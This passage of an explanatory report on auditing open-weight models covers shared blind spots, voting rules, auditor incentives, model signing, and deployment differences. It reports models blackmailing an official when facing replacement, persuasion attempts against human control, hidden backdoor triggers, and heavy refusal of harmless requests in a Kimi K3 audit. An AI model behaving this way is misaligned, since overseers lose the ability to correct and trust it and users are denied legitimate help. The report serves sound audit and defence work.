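ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)].

The first term is what independent judges would produce, and the second is what correlation adds. In tests on 15 open-weight models, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of probe. Most of the differences between pairs came from the models' accuracy. A laboratory should therefore not pick an inaccurate judge only because it is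 unusual.

Using different types of tool doesn't guarantee different errors either. The same experiments compared models' written answers with probes that read their activations. The probes accepted fewer false statements because they were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised scoring models and ordinary language models also tended to be wrong on the same cases.

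Laboratories can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as claims that one number is smaller than another and that it is larger. If two judges accept both statements, they certainly share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

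None of these experiments measured how often professional audits of a model miss the same backdoor. The nearest evidence comes from *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), in which people looked for flaws that a researcher had planted in AI experiments. Single audits fully identified 17% of the flaws, and pooling three to six audits raised this to 42%, but 48% of the flaws were not even partly identified by anyone. If every flaw had been equally hard to find and all misses had been independent, pooling should have identified nearly 60%.

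### What laboratories have in common

Some causes of shared error are easy to list before an audit begins. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest recording any model family, training data, tools, safety filters and hosting that an AI auditor shares with the system it examines. The ministry could ask its three laboratories for a similar list of what they share with one another.

Shared benchmarks would come first, then shared threat lists, which set out the faults an audit should look for. If every laboratory copies its list from the same government guidance, and that guidance covers foreign propaganda but not drug companies, none of them will look for the backdoor the ministry fears.

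Tools are another source. Three laboratories that all run Microsoft's backdoor scanner, or all compare the model with the same supposedly clean relative, will have the same gaps. They may also share a judge model, the software that runs the weights, or researchers who trained in the same group. (They may depend on the same source of money too, which affects what they are willing to report as well as what they can find.)

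The ministry could assign one laboratory to search the weights, another to test the model on real letters, and a third to examine whatever fine-tuning data the developer will show. Their work would also need to overlap somewhat, since a method that fails for one laboratory may work for another. It would help if the laboratories wrote their threat lists and first reports separately and then compared them, because a disagreement could expose a mistake, as it did in the Llama test.

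If the ministry tests its laboratories with planted faults, it can also measure how much their misses overlap. Suppose it gives all three the same 40 altered copies of the model, and each laboratory catches 20. If their misses are independent, about five faults should escape all three. If 15 escape, the laboratories share a large blind spot, and the ministry can see what those 15 faults have in common. The measurement covers only faults that somebody thought of planting, and some faults may be impossible to find with any efficient search.

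### A finding can be replayed

A laboratory that finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a fingerprint of the model file, the exact input, the settings and the number of runs. Anyone with suitable computers can then try the input on the same weights. If a phrase makes the model play down a complaint in 17% of its answers, a second laboratory that runs it 30 times has a 99.6% chance of seeing this at least once. The second laboratory doesn't need to trust the first or know how it found the phrase.

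Replay works only if others have the materials. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI systems that answer questions from documents, requires usable evidence to cite sources the reader can obtain and to come from software the reader can run. Its example is a tool that a bank or government could not use because the licence forbade commercial use. A finding about the ministry's model would likewise be hard to check if it depended on confidential letters or a laboratory's private software.

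A second laboratory can't confirm a clean report by repeating the first one's tests. If it runs the same 100,000 prompts and also finds nothing, that shows the first laboratory ran them honestly, but not that the model is safe on prompts neither of them tried. Support for a clean report has to come mainly from the methods the laboratory used and how often they detect faults that are known to be present.

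Replay can establish that a behaviour exists, but not who put it there or whether it matters, so someone still has to judge what a finding means. The false alarm in Jane Street's contest, for example, was reproducible.

### Voting, unanimity and a single finding

The ministry needs a rule for handling disagreement among its auditors. Suppose it has five laboratories that each wrongly report a fault in 5% of clean models, and assume for now that their errors are independent. The table compares four rules, first for laboratories that each catch half of all faults and then for weaker ones that each catch a fifth. The last row assumes that every real fault but only one in ten false alarms can be reproduced.

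| The ministry rejects the model if | Faults caught, if each laboratory catches 50% | Faults caught, if each catches 20% | Clean models rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five laboratories report a fault | 3.1% | 0.03% | Under 0.0001% |
| At least three report a fault | 50% | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| At least one reports a fault | 96.9% | 67.2% | 22.6% |
| At least one reports a fault that another can reproduce | 96.9% | 67.2% | 2.5% |

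Majority voting works badly when most laboratories are likely to miss the fault. If each laboratory has a 20% chance of detecting a fault, a majority vote among five is much less likely to catch it than any one of them alone. Requiring all five to agree before rejecting a model would let nearly every fault through.

Majority votes also discard correct minority answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper explains that no way of combining the answers could pick out the correct minority without outside information. An auditor who has found a trigger phrase can supply that information by giving the phrase to the other laboratories.

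Averaging has a similar weakness. *aipsy-judge* (2026), on judging whether chatbots are psychologically safe, warns that if one member of a panel misses serious failures, an equal-weight average makes the panel's result more lenient. If five laboratories averaged their risk scores and only one had found a serious problem, the average could still look reassuring.

Acting on any alarm catches the most faults but also rejects many clean models. If 50 in 1,000 models are faulty, the third rule rejects about 48 of them along with 215 clean ones. A competitor could also try to block a supplier by persuading one laboratory to complain. As faults become rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. Shenoy and colleagues calculated that if only 1% of the projects their auditors examined were sabotaged, about 1.6% of the auditors' alarms would be genuine.

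An alarm without supporting evidence carries little weight. If one of the five 50% laboratories reports a fault and the other four report none, the probability of a fault is about 3.9%, slightly lower than the 5% the ministry started with, because the four clean reports outweigh the one alarm. If the laboratory also provides a phrase that reliably alters the summaries, the clean reports are almost no evidence against a fault, because the other four laboratories never tried that phrase.

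The ministry should therefore pause when any laboratory reports a serious fault, ask at least one other to reproduce it, and reject the model if the fault is real and would matter in the ministry's work. Pausing is worthwhile if the probability of a fault, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm from the delay. If a biased model would do 100 times as much damage as a month's delay, any probability above 1% justifies waiting a month. A laboratory's suspicion can be a reason to investigate even without a reproducible example, and the ministry shouldn't treat the missing details as a clean report.

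When auditors are likely to share a weakness, their agreement on "no fault" deserves extra scrutiny. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this to panels of fact-checking models. It estimates when the models are prone to miss the same errors and sends the riskiest "accept" verdicts to be checked against evidence. If three clean reports all relied on the same judge model, the ministry would have reason to ask people to reread a sample of the transcripts.

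Shared errors can also produce false alarms. Five laboratories using the same probe might all flag a sound model because of a harmless quirk, so the ministry should ask for a reproducible example even when the laboratories all agree. The one-finding rule doesn't remove shared blind spots either. If none of the five laboratories can detect 30% of faults, and each catches half of all faults, together they will catch about 70%, rather than the 97% they would catch if their misses were independent.

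### Pooling audits when some auditors lie

A dishonest auditor who invents a fault in an open-weight model will be caught when others can't reproduce it, but one who finds a fault and doesn't report it is much harder to catch. Dishonest auditors can outvote honest ones under majority voting, but they can't overturn a finding that anyone can reproduce.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voting system designed to work even if up to 30% of participants are malicious. People, language models and ordinary programs vote on separate steps of a model's written reasoning. They submit their votes in scrambled form and reveal them later, so they can't copy one another. However, the calculation behind the 30% figure assumes that honest auditors' errors are independent, so a misleading step that fools most of them for the same reason could still win the vote.

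*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AUDITOPUS, which addresses the narrower question of whether a model gives a certain answer at different rates for two groups of people. In one test, a model labelled 20.8% of online comments mentioning Christians as toxic and 43.6% of those mentioning Muslims, a difference of 22.8 percentage points. A difference of five points or less counted as fair.

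Hospitals, employers and charities may each hold only some of the data needed for such a test, and privacy rules may stop them from sharing it. In AUDITOPUS, each auditor works through its own data in rounds.

1. The auditor draws 300 new inputs from its data and runs them through the model.
2. It updates four totals: how many inputs it has tried from each group, and how many in each group got the answer in question.
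3. It signs the totals and sends them to a few other auditors, who pass them on.
4. Every auditor checks the new totals against what the same sender reported before, gives suspicious additions less weight, and adds everything up.

Adding the auditors' counts together gives the right overall difference even if one auditor has mostly Christian comments and another has mostly Muslim ones. Averaging the auditors' separate results could give a very different figure.

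Without a defence, the totals are easy to manipulate because nobody can see the inputs behind them. When auditors exchanged their results only once, two liars among 22 auditors were enough to make the model above look fair. Rounds of fixed size limit how much each auditor can contribute, and they also create a history of its totals. An honest auditor's rates change only by chance, because it keeps sampling from the same data, but a liar trying to cancel the honest results has to keep adjusting its numbers. AUDITOPUS gives each new batch a weight of 1/(1 + S)², where S is how many standard deviations the batch is from what the sender's earlier totals predict. A batch three standard deviations away gets a sixteenth of the normal weight. S is capped at 8, so every batch keeps at least 1/81.

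Biswas and colleagues tested this on two models and two datasets, with 20 honest auditors and up to 19 dishonest ones (49% of the total). The very unfair and moderately unfair cases never passed as fair, even with 19 dishonest auditors. Of the two cases just outside the limit, one passed in 20% of runs with 19 dishonest auditors, and the other passed in every run. The second was only one percentage point over the limit, and it passed half the time even when all the auditors were honest.

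The liars in these tests worked for the model's provider but didn't coordinate with one another, and they all changed their numbers in response to the honest auditors. A liar who made up a set of rates at the start and stuck to it would look consistent. Biswas and colleagues argue that such a liar couldn't cancel out the honest results as they arrive, but they didn't test one in their experiments.

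Fairness statistics suit this kind of pooling because every input contributes a little to the same average. A few bad reports shift the average slightly, and more honest data makes it more precise. But a search for hidden behaviour may depend on a single input out of millions. If one auditor finds that input and 19 do not, averaging their results would obscure the discovery.

The AUDITOPUS defence could make this worse. If an auditor saw no failures in 3,000 prompts, then found a trigger and reported 20 failures in the next 300, the system would give the new batch the minimum weight of 1/81 because it differs so much from the auditor's history. The ministry could sensibly use AUDITOPUS to learn whether a model summarises men's and women's complaints differently across several hospitals, without collecting their letters in one place. For a suspected backdoor, the ministry would need the auditor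 to send the trigger.

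## Who the auditors are, who pays them and what they can afford

A laboratory that finds a trigger phrase in the health ministry's model might not publish it because the developer funds the laboratory, its government wants the purchase to go ahead, or it hopes for early access to the next model. A laboratory with no such motive may lack the money or the machines to search properly.

### Four kinds of independence

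An auditor can be independent of the developer's money, the developer's permission, a government's interests, and the other auditors. One kind of independence doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a state-funded university group may need nothing from a foreign developer but still hesitate to embarrass its own country's trade ministry.

Open weights by themselves provide only independence from permission, but that is worth a good deal. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, describe how researchers at New York University received a cease-and-desist order while studying Facebook's advertising system, and how Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Even invited investigators work within limits. After OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven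 agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

An auditor who has downloaded the weights can choose the questions, take as long as necessary and publish without showing the developer a draft. The auditor still needs the developer's permission to examine anything the developer has not released, such as training data or an upcoming model. Brundage and colleagues warn that assessors who depend on a company for access to future models may feel pressure to soften their conclusions.

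| Independence from | What can go wrong without it | Do open weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's money | The auditor softens its findings to win more work | No, but somebody else can commission the audit |
| The developer's permission | The developer limits the questions, the time or the publication | Yes for the published file, no for early access or training data |
| A government's interests | The auditor hides or exaggerates faults to suit policy | No |
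| The other auditors | Several auditors repeat one mistake | No |

### Paying pollution auditors in Gujarat

Some of the strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from a field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

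Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others had four changes over two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
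2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "back-checks" typically took place about ten days after the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

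Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. In a later summary, Duflo and colleagues write that auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit for particulate matter when 59% were. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the incentives made the difference, rather than the choice of firms.

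The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest plants, which face the regulator's harshest penalties. Gujarat adopted the reforms in January 2015.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They think the changes support one another. Without back-checks, for instance, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. They caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, although in a later summary they wrote that adapted versions of the reforms would probably work elsewhere.

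### How far the experiment applies to models

The reforms in Gujarat mainly addressed dishonesty and skimped work. Auditors there knew how to measure smoke and waste water, but their readings were wrong because they had no financial incentive to be accurate. Paying model auditors centrally would remove a reason to hide faults, but it wouldn't make faults easier to find, and even an honest, well-paid auditor can miss a backdoor.

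Back-checks are easier with models than with factories in one respect, because a model file doesn't change, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. Rerunning the agreed tests would therefore expose an auditor who invented results, but not one who ignored everything those tests didn't cover.

The ministry could test for that by planting harmless faults in copies of its model. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which an employer randomly changes something and pays the monitor according to whether the monitor reports the change. They regarded back-checks as a good substitute in Gujarat. With open weights, the ministry could use Rahman's scheme directly and pay laboratories a bonus for each planted fault they find.

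The low price of audits in Gujarat was a warning sign, and the ministry can watch for similarly low prices. Running three million prompts through DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost a little over $10,000 at the prices given earlier, so a laboratory that offers to do it for $5,000 needs to explain how it can charge so little.

Buyers may find it harder to reproduce the effect on pollution. A factory can cut its emissions after a bad report, but a model's developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Better audits could still influence the developer's next model if enough buyers refuse the current one.

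### Rules for keeping auditors honest

Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and found five main design choices: what to audit and how broadly, how to keep the auditor independent, what access and legal protection to provide, what professional standards to require, and what must happen after the audit. They warn that if a company chooses and pays its auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences, the result may be no better than a self-audit.

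Other research agrees with the Gujarat results. Car owners who can choose their inspector favour lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with factories they had visited before. Auditors also tend to be more lenient with clients who might buy other services from them. Evidence on forcing companies to change auditors is more mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but has to learn the business.

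Raji and colleagues therefore want a regulator or accreditation body to choose auditors, or a central fund to pay them. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors, and a national system for reporting harm caused by algorithms, so that auditors know where to look first.

Brundage and colleagues add more specific rules for AI. Lead auditors should not own shares in the company they examine. Audit firms should not depend heavily on one client or mix auditing with consulting. People who move between an AI company and an audit firm should observe a cooling-off period. Public registers should list conflicts of interest. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

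They acknowledge that experts are scarce and that many hold shares in AI companies, so they would let former employees do narrow technical tasks if the audit firm discloses the connection. They suggest that insurers, business customers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay instead, but consider the evidence too thin to recommend one.

Often nobody pays to audit a model that is free to download. Buyers could pay, but they also have an interest in the result. An official who has already announced a ministry's new model, for example, may not want an audit to find a trigger phrase. The ministry could reduce this problem by having another public body hold the contract, choose at random from a list of qualified laboratories, pay a fixed fee and publish every report.

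### Who examines open models in practice

Government institutes have some of the largest teams. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said that AISI had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that CAISI had substantially less. Among the non-profits, METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time in organisations dedicated to testing the safety of the most advanced AI, and those people also had to examine closed models.

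Non-profit evaluators get their money partly from donations and partly from payments by AI companies. Commercial laboratories such as Neo Research and large firms such as Microsoft publish useful work on open models, but they may sell related products or compete with the models' developers. University researchers can usually publish what they like, but journals and conferences reward new methods more than the careful, routine audits that buyers need.

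Individuals have the fewest obligations and usually the fewest resources. The people who solved Jane Street's Game of Life puzzle did not have a government institute's budget. Outsiders can notice what an official tester overlooks. Raji and colleagues describe how NIST, the American standards agency, tested face-recognition systems for years but began measuring differences between demographic groups only after Gender Shades, an outside audit, had drawn attention to the problem. NIST found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

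This workforce is also concentrated in a few places. All eight founding members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards, are in the United States or Britain. Brundage and colleagues found little outside assessment of advanced Chinese systems, even though many of the most widely used open models are Chinese.

### Many possible auditors, few actual ones

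Supporters of open-source software often quote the programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that, given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. The history of open-source software contains evidence both for and against it. The same argument seems to apply to open weights, since anybody can look for faults in them.

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that a large share of websites used for encryption. A missing check let attackers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and keys. Anyone could read the faulty code, yet it remained in released versions for about two years, until 2014. Many large companies relied on OpenSSL, but the project had one full-time worker and received only about $2,000 a year in donations. Still, engineers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found the flaw independently, and once it was public, any programmer could check the flaw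 and its fix. Technology companies then began to fund essential projects like OpenSSL.

The xz case, in 2024, was a deliberate attack. Somebody using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, then added a backdoor that could give an attacker control of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks after the first affected release, while investigating why logins were taking half a second too long. Few stable systems had installed an affected version by then. Freund could trace the delay to its cause because xz is open source, but no organised review had found the backdoor, and he might easily have ignored the delay.

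Model weights are harder to audit than either. Freund could trace a symptom to code that a programmer can read, but an auditor who notices a strange summary finds only numbers. A backdoor in a model also doesn't have to slow anything down. The xz attacker put part of the backdoor only in the packages people installed, so even a careful reader of the public code repository would have missed that part.

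There is also an economic reason why many potential auditors may produce few audits. Suppose that n ministries would each gain b from a public audit, and that any one of them could pay its cost, c, which is less than b. Each would prefer another to pay. If they can't coordinate and all reason alike, the standard game-theory solution is for each to pay with a certain probability, and the chance that none does is

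(c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

When the audit costs half of what it is worth to each ministry, the chance that none of them commissions it is 25% with two ministries, 46% with ten and nearly 50% with 100. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Ministries can avoid it by talking to one another and sharing the cost. Otherwise, a model's popularity may make each user more confident that somebody else has checked it.

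### Are rivals better auditors than friends?

A simple calculation only partly supports the idea that clearance of the ministry's model by both American and Chinese laboratories is more convincing than clearance by two allies. Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance of a hidden fault at 5%, and each laboratory has an independent 50% chance of finding a real fault. A laboratory friendly to the developer conceals four out of five faults it finds, while a hostile one publishes them all.

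| Who issued the two clean reports | Remaining chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Two friendly laboratories | 4.1% |
| One friendly and one hostile laboratory | 2.3% |
| Two hostile laboratories | 1.3% |

When two auditors report no faults in a model, their reports are most credible if both are critics of the developer, less credible if they are rivals of each other, and least credible if both are friends of the developer. This is because an auditor's willingness to expose the developer matters more than its relationship with the other auditor. When an auditor does report a fault, the report is more believable from a laboratory friendly to the developer than from a hostile one, unless others can reproduce the fault.

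Rival countries may still help by looking for different problems, since each worries about the other's propaganda and spies. But they won't necessarily publish what they find. A security service that finds a trigger in a rival's model might prefer to exploit it, or to keep its methods secret.

American evaluations of Chinese models show how national interests can affect an audit. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the evaluation came under a government plan that also aimed to track the spread of foreign AI and gauge global competition.

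One can object that such an agency has a stake in the result, and that adoption reflects the market rather than a fault in the model. Security comparisons also need care, because a bare weights file lacks a vendor's filters. These objections concern which questions the agency chose and which conclusions it emphasised, but they don't show that its measurements were wrong. NIST also published a "CCP alignment score", named after the Chinese Communist Party, when it evaluated Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking. An American buyer may care a great deal about that score, but it has little to do with whether a model summarises medical letters fairly.

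The same agency has also published findings that favour a Chinese developer. NIST found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than the most cost-competitive American reference model on five of seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, it was between 53% cheaper and 41% more expensive. This result is more credible because the agency had no obvious national reason to exaggerate it.

A government can also have conflicting interests in an audit's results. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) compares the model's 32.2% in the joint British and American test with an average of 76.2% for leading American models, which the testers did not name. An American agency might want a Chinese model to look weak to customers but dangerous to lawmakers. Britain's participation is only a limited check on this, because the two countries are close allies and UK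 AISI and CAISI published their results together.

Chinese institutions test Chinese models too. In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper mention a government-affiliated think tank that examined 15 leading Chinese open models for coding, looking for misuse and other risks. Such an institute may be reluctant to harm a national export, but Chinese officials have reason to want safe models at home.

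The two countries' verdicts can be compared only if their evaluators test the same file and publish enough for each to repeat the other's work. Secret test questions make this harder. CAISI built a private software test, PortBench, and used it in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4. This keeps developers from training on the questions, but rival evaluators can't check the score. The contents list of *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast from CISS at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the turn towards closed benchmarks "worrying". Evaluators could compromise by publishing a fingerprint of the questions before the test and the questions afterwards.

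Loke and Casper argue that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the United States and China, because each side can inspect the files without trusting the other or building special infrastructure. They propose starting with a technical working group, which might later agree on shared standards for high-risk open models and limits on dangerous abilities. They recognise that either government could be tempted to use safety standards as a weapon. For a buyer in a third country, the group's most useful product would be a list of reproducible findings, rather than a joint verdict whose wording the two governments might have negotiated.

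### What access, data and computing power each contribute

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an audit gains from deeper access to a model, more data, and more computing power. They trained probes (here, small neural networks) to carry out three audit tasks, and ran each combination of resources 64 times. Access ranged from the model's answers alone to its internal activations. They measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the size of the probe.

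In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a simple classifier treated two groups of people. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The small gain from deeper access makes sense because this kind of unfairness is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can see without it.

The second task was to detect a developer who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however much data it had. Access to the classifier's raw scores and activations helped most. Extra data helped little beyond about 100 queries per model.

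The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect detection would score 1.

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no activations | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts and activations from one layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts and activations from one layer | 0.98 |

One layer of activations therefore improved the score slightly more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. Further layers added almost nothing on average, and a probe 25 times larger improved the score by 0.035 at most.

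But with the most data and full access, the average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie the probes were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. More data often made the probes slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they became too specialised. Open weights give an auditor full access, but the auditor also needs examples that resemble the fault, and the ministry has none of its suspected backdoor.

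Goyal and colleagues' measure of compute also leaves out the computer that runs the model, which is the largest machine in a real audit. Their biggest language-model probes had about 30,000 weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026) explains that the model uses only about 104 billion of its weights at a time, but the computer still has to store them all.

The compressed weights Moonshot published take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Spheron, which rents out computing power. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, says the model barely fits on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The table combines the minimum requirements from both sources.

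| Type of chip | Fewest needed to run Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 |
| AMD MI355X | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 or GB200 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 32 |

Renting eight B300s for four weeks would cost about $27,000, assuming a price of $5 per chip per hour and excluding the researchers' salaries. A government institute could easily afford that, but many students and volunteers could not.

Fine-tuning, the most useful method in the sandbagging game, can need far more memory. Adjusting every weight of Kimi K3 in the usual way would take about 34 terabytes, with two bytes for each weight, two for its gradient and eight for the optimiser's running averages. That would fill nearly 120 B300 chips, not counting the activations. Methods that need less memory train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged, but the auditor still has to hold the whole model in memory.

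An auditor without such machines could send prompts to a host, which is much cheaper but usually doesn't give access to the activations. A public computing centre could run the model and provide activations to many auditors, as Jane Street did on a small scale for its contest. The auditors would then need the centre's permission, and an error in its software could affect all their results.

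## Whether the model in use is the model that was audited

Even a well-funded, independent laboratory audits one model file in one set-up. Before a clerk at the health ministry reads a summary written by the model, somebody has to download the model, load it into serving software, write instructions for it, and connect it to filters and tools. They may also compress it or train it further. Each step can change the model's answers. If the ministry rents the model from a host, it can't see most of these steps.

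### Checking the download

The download is the easiest step to check. A cryptographic hash, which Choi and colleagues used to fingerprint training data, works equally well for a model. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello", with a capital letter, gives a result that begins 185f8db3. Anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same result, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash. If the three laboratories publish the hash of the model they examined, the ministry's technicians can compare it with the hash of their own copy.

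The check has to cover more than the weights. One copy of Kimi K3 on Hugging Face has 118 files, including settings and several Python programs. The loading instructions for Moonshot AI's own copy turn on the option "trust_remote_code", which lets programs from the download run on the user's machine. Somebody could tamper with one of these programs without changing any of the weights. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual solution, a manifest that lists every file with its hash.

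A hash published beside the model gives little protection if an attacker controls the website, because the attacker can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem because the developer signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact manifest. The free tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* checks a model's files against a signature and the signer's claimed identity.

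Signing models is fairly new. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model site, Kaggle, has also integrated the format.

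A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved the files, but not that they are safe, since a developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. A valid signature would not have exposed the xz attack either, because Jia Tan was a trusted maintainer. Nor can a signature show what a remote host is running, because the host can display the right hash and load a different file. The laboratories could sign their reports together with the manifest, so that the ministry knows which files each report covers.

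### What can change after the download

Compressing a model usually means quantising it, or storing each weight in fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so a weight of 0.337 might be rounded to 0.3. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report that models with minor changes of this kind often pick the same token as the original more than 95% of the time. An audit of the original model is therefore a good guide to the quantised model's general ability, but a weaker guide to hidden faults, because an attacker could train a model so that a fault appears only after rounding.

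Fine-tuning deliberately changes a model's weights, and it can accidentally weaken refusals. Bad findings from an earlier audit are more likely to still apply than good ones. A backdoor in the original model will probably survive fine-tuning, as backdoors did in the sleeper-agent experiments, but a clean audit of the original can't cover what the model learned from the new examples.

Serving software uses a chat template to convert each conversation into the token sequence the model expects, then runs the calculation and picks the next token. An outdated template can impair a model even when its weights are intact. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, vLLM's account of debugging Kimi K2's tool calls, advises users to choose copies with updated templates. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens,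 and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. An audit run on other software would not have revealed either problem.

Even software that works properly doesn't give identical answers every time. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size alone changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens in several open models. At 0.5% per token, nearly four in five 300-token answers would contain at least one changed token. This matters little for an audit that measures failure rates over many runs, but it makes a dishonest host harder to distinguish from an honest one.

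The ministry also writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before each letter. A single line can change a model's behaviour, as the line about the current year did for one model in Jane Street's contest. Behavioural tests run with a different prompt may therefore not be valid for the ministry's system, although a search of the weights still is.

Filters can block a harmful answer or wrongly discard a harmless one, so a test made through a filter measures the filter and the model together. An audit of the model without its tools doesn't cover the risks those tools add. A model that only summarises letters can mislead the reader, but the same model with access to email can send a patient's records to a stranger.

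### Kimi K3 in two settings

An August 2026 audit of Kimi K3 suggests how much the set-up can matter. In *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) of Anzen Research concentrated on the model's conduct because UK AISI and CAISI had already measured its cyber abilities. Agarwal tested the model in two settings. The first was Moonshot's own service, with reasoning on and the company's filter active. The second used the official weights on servers run by another company, Together, with reasoning off and no such filter.

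One test came from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, in which a model working for a simulated company can read the company's emails and may face replacement. Some models responded by blackmailing an official. Agarwal ran this scenario 100 times in each setting, without real tools.

| What Agarwal measured | Moonshot's service, reasoning on | Official weights at Together, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
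| Misaligned conduct in the blackmail scenario | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Harmless requests refused | 70% | 4% |
| Unsafe requests refused | 98% | 86.5% |
| Persuasion attempts in the "undermining control" category | 7% | 95% |

The difference in blackmail is very unlikely to be due to chance. But reasoning was on in one setting and off in the other, so the gaps can't be attributed to the host or its filter alone. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the same weights on the same machines with reasoning on and off, each time with and without the filter.

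The filter probably explains much of the gap in refusing harmless requests. Agarwal reports that Moonshot's service returned an empty answer to most of the harmless prompts in that test, which suggests that something blocked them before or after the model handled them.

This is a small audit by one author, and the report is inconsistent. It says all its logs are public but also says Kimi K3's item-by-item results on the knowledge tests are missing. In the main text, 22% and 26% come from two ways of scoring the same runs at Together, but an appendix labels them as the difference between the two settings. The appendix also gives refusal figures that don't match the main text. The numbers should therefore count as provisional until someone recalculates them from the raw logs. Other laboratories can also repeat the blackmail test, since Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment* provides the code.

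If the ministry ran Kimi K3 on its own machines, the model would run without Moonshot's filter. The ministry might also turn reasoning off to get faster answers. An audit of Moonshot's service would then be a poor guide to how the ministry's copy behaves.

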